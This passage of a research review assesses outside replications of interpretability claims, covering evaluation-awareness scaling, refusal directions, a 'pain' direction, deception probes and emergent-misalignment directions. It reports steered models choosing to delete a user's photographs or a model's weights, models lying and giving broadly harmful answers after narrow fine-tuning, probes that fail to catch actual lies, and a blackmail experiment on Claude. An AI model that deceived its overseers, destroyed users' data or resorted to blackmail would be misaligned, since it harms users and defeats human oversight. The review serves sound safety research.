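Ronge and colleagues deliberately looked for failures and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. Their study therefore shows that bad labels and awkward steering are easy to find in these SAEs, but not how common they are. It is also weaker evidence about Anthropic's units than about the general method, because Anthropic's largest SAE had about a thousand times as many units and its labels came from a different process.

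### Two claims about evaluation awareness

Noël reanalysed two studies of how evaluation awareness varies with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that evaluation-awareness scores rise with size across 15 models, with a correlation of 0.600. Each score comes from the model's best layer, and larger models tend to have more layers to pick from, which could create a false trend.

Noël estimated that the picking explains 30% of a typical model's score. The amount hardly depended on model size, and subtracting each model's amount from its score lowered the correlation only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël concludes that the claim survives. But with 15 models, the 95% interval around 0.561 runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.83, even if related models count as independent.

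The claim has also survived only one correction. Noël could not compare the scores with those of content-free directions, because that would have required the original contrast sets and new runs on models of up to 70 billion parameters. The correction also does not address Noël's main finding, that rewording the contrast set can reverse such a trend.

Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen family out of their main analysis because its small models had suspiciously high scores, which they may have got by seeing the test questions in training. In Noël's experiment, the small Qwen models outscored the large ones under 18 of the 36 pairs of framings. If the small models had memorised the questions, they should have done well whatever the framing. The pattern that led to the exclusion may therefore have come from the choice of prompts, although Noël doesn't claim to have shown this.

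Manek reported that the layer with the highest score shifts as models grow. Noël resampled the test items and found that the best layer moved across 26% of the network in a typical model and across 83% in the worst case. Several layers score almost equally well, so small changes in the items can change which one scores highest. The best layer may still shift with model size, but these data can't show that it does.

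### Is refusal a single direction?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in many chat models. Removing it makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Other groups have since tested this claim on more kinds of refusal and more models.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* builds a separate direction for each of 11 categories of prompts. Some categories are harmful requests, and others are incomplete questions, requests for things a model can't do, or questions that treat it as a person. The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to orthogonal. Noise may explain part of the difference, because each direction came from only 32 prompts on each side of the comparison. But most of the directions share the same harmless prompts, which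 would make them look more alike than they are.

Steering with any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information. This similarity is partly due to the design, because the researchers chose steering strengths at which models refused at least 90% of harmful requests. But the pattern was also similar at weaker strengths.

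Ablation separated the categories more clearly. Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable and personal requests. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories reduced refusal of every kind. So whether refusal seems to have a single direction depends on which refusals the contrast set contains. The original finding holds for refusals of harmful requests, the kind it was based on.

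Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, rebuilt the direction in 11 chat models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. In ten of them, adding the direction at a suitable strength made the model refuse 50% to 100% of held-out harmless requests. The exception was Mistral-7B, which reached only 20% on harmless requests and had refused only 9% of harmful ones before the direction was added. These results strongly support the causal part of the original claim.

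They also carried the refusal direction from one model to another, using a linear map trained for each pair to predict the second model's activations from the first's. With a map trained on ordinary questions, the carried direction had 54% of the effect of the second model's own direction. This rose to 102% when they added unlabelled harmful and harmless requests to the map's training data, and 16 of each were enough. Random directions had at most 1% of the effect.

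The 102% is less surprising than it looks, because a map trained on harmful and harmless requests learns where the second model places those two groups. Applying the map to the difference between the groups in the first model should therefore roughly give the second model's difference of means, which is its own refusal direction. The 54% is better evidence that the two models represent refusal in corresponding ways, because that map was not trained on those requests.

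Neither result tests whether the direction represents refusal, as its name implies. The direction comes from harmful and harmless instructions in every model, and Noël's word counter could tell such instructions apart almost perfectly. The direction could instead represent harmful content, which the model then refuses, and it would replicate just as well across 11 models or more.

### A direction for pain

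In *The Pain Axis* (September 2026), Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported a direction for pain in open models. With this direction added, fine-tuned models pressed a button described as deleting a user's photographs or a model's weights in 50% to 94% of trials, compared with at most 5% without it. A fear direction of the same length did not have this effect.

Two months later, Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, rebuilt the pain direction for Llama-3.1-8B with the same recipe. Its cosine with the original was 1.0000, as expected from an exact repeat. Ferrara then gave Qwen2.5-32B a new choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction, and in 16% to 29% with a direction built in the same way for a rival concept, sadness. So the effect survived a new version of the task.

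Ferrara found less support for the direction's name, "pain". Ferrara had a model continue prompts ending in "I feel:" while steering it along the direction. At the three lower strengths, words such as "guilty", "ashamed" and "worthless" appeared in 3, 9 and 10 of 10 continuations. None of the 160 continuations across all directions and strengths contained words for physical pain. "Self-reproach" would describe this behaviour better than "pain", though the test was small and pain need not be physical. *The Pain Axis* also describes the direction as responding to harm aimed at the model and not to a user's suffering. Ferrara confirmed this in some early and middle layers but found the opposite in late ones.

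Ferrara mainly tested whether models can report the added direction, and they almost never did. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 steered trials. This is a problem for anyone who relies on models to describe their own states, but it is little evidence of what the direction represents.

*The Pain Axis* reports that the direction is active in conversations where the user insults or dismisses the model. Without steering, however, the model never pressed the harmful button in 560 choices made after such conversations. Researchers can produce the behaviour by adding the direction, but there is no evidence that the direction causes it in ordinary use.

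### Personas, deception and misalignment

Several groups have repeated the persona-vector recipe. Besides the studies described earlier, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) applies it to successive training checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B and repeats the experiments on Apertus 8B, a multilingual model with different training data. The models vary a lot across this work, but this study, Feng and colleagues, and Wu and Henriksson all used GPT-4.1-mini to score traits, so any bias in that judge would affect all three.

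Deception probes have a poor record in independent tests. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on models told to be honest or deceptive and tested them on models that deceived without being told to. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained on such instructions do not consistently rank a model's actual lies in a game. As a control, the researchers inserted responses that made no claim and so could not be lies, and the probes still distinguished the two instructions. A high AUROC can therefore mean that a probe has detected the instruction to lie. Earlier tests by Von Klinski and colleagues pointed to a similar confound.

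One response is to build a separate probe for each kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe built for a given kind was among the top three at detecting it in 8 of 16 cases. If 16 probes were competing, chance alone would give about three such cases. The probes therefore seem to capture something specific, but half were not among the top three at their own task. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) adds that the directions that detect deception do not always control it.

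*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows how easily a failed replication can look like a success. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it give harmful answers in general, which is called emergent misalignment. The paper finds a direction for this in four models and subtracts it while they answer 115 questions. In Qwen, this reduced the number of misaligned answers from 70 to 32, and subtracting a direction carried over from Gemma reduced it to 27.

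However, a random direction and a deliberately wrong one each had at least half as much effect as the direction from Gemma. The researchers tried six such transfers between models. All six reduced misalignment, but none passed all three controls. Within a single model, three of the four directions passed. The fourth, in Gemma, failed against one random direction and passed against three others.

That last result is a reason to be cautious about studies with only one random control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compares its directions with a single random set, which lowered misalignment by just 0.7%. The researchers acknowledge that another random set might have behaved differently, and that their directions account for far more of the activation than random ones do. Their control therefore can't distinguish the effect of removing these particular directions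 from the effect of removing any directions the model uses heavily.

### The outcomes side by side

The table covers claims tested by someone other than the original researchers. It includes Ma and colleagues' work on reasoning units. They tested units from several SAEs but did not report separately on the ones in the original claim.

| Claim | Tested by | What changed | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
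| Emotion vectors are arranged like human emotions | Hollowell | Model, and new stories from the same prompt | Existence; the name for valence but not securely for arousal; cause not tested |
| A "desperate" vector increases cheating | Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues | Models and tasks | Existence; cause in Qwen but not on one Gemma task; name disputed |
| SAE units have meaningful labels and can steer a model | Ronge and colleagues | Model, SAEs and prompts | Existence; name and cause for some units |
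| SAE units represent reasoning | Ma and colleagues | Texts, and some of the models | Existence; not the name; cause barely tested |
| Evaluation awareness rises with model size | Noël | A correction to the original scores | The trend, after one correction; name in doubt |
| The best layer for evaluation awareness shifts with size | Noël | Resampled test items | Impossible to tell |
| One direction controls refusal | *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Kinds of refusal | Existence; cause for harmful requests; a narrower name |
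| One direction controls refusal | Armstrong and colleagues | Models | Existence and cause in ten of 11 models; name not tested |
| A pain direction leads to harmful choices | Ferrara | The choice on offer, and new questions | Existence and cause; name in doubt |
| Probes detect lying | Von Klinski and colleagues | Prompts that separate lying from disobedience | Existence; not the name for most probes; cause not tested |

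In these cases, the feature usually exists and often has some effect on behaviour. The name given to the feature is the part of the claim that most often fails to replicate. We would expect this pattern if the main problem is the elicitation dataset.

### Why there is no survival rate

The percentage of rows in which a claim survived would be meaningless, because it would mix exact reruns with much harder tests and the cases are not a fair sample.

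Researchers tend to test claims they already doubt. Suppose that 70 of 100 published claims are sound and 30 are not, and that other groups test 7 of the sound claims and 15 of the unsound ones. Only 32% of the tested claims will survive, although 70% of the published claims are sound.

Outsiders can't read Claude's activations because the model is closed, so Hollowell and Ronge et al. had to test Anthropic's claims on other companies' models. A successful test supports the claim about Claude only indirectly, and the claim may still be true of Claude if the test fails. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the blackmail experiment, because it used an unreleased version of Claude.

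Reanalysis is possible only if the original researchers release their data. Noël could examine the two evaluation-awareness studies because both groups had published their scores, and argues that this should count in their favour. Researchers who release everything may also be more careful than average, which would make reanalysed studies hold up better than the rest, though their mistakes are the only ones that anyone can find.

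Unsuccessful attempts are also less likely to be published. A group that tries a published steering method and can't get it to work will often just use another one.

Some audits report how often results can be obtained again, but a claim based on a confounded feature would pass that test. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), AI agents reproduced 1,299 of 1,695 quantitative claims (76.6%) from 20 scientific papers. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifiability in machine learning, cites an earlier study in which 63.5% of papers were replicable, rising to 85% when the original authors helped.

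Two audits are closer to this subject. *Mechanist* (2026) has AI agents reproduce 16 recent interpretability papers on nine topics, but it grades how well the agents did the work, not how many of the papers' claims held up. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluates interpretability research done by AI agents. In one case, a research agent reported a correlation of 0.66, and the evaluating agent got 0.72 in all three attempts. The discrepancy suggests a problem in the original evaluation, even though the new number is more favourable.

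To measure a meaningful survival rate, someone would have to draw claims at random, for instance from all the papers on feature steering at one year's conferences, and test separately whether each feature exists, whether its name is accurate and whether it causes the behaviour. With 50 claims, the margin of error would be up to 14 percentage points. That would be enough to tell whether most names survive, if the sample included claims about closed models and the companies let outsiders test them.
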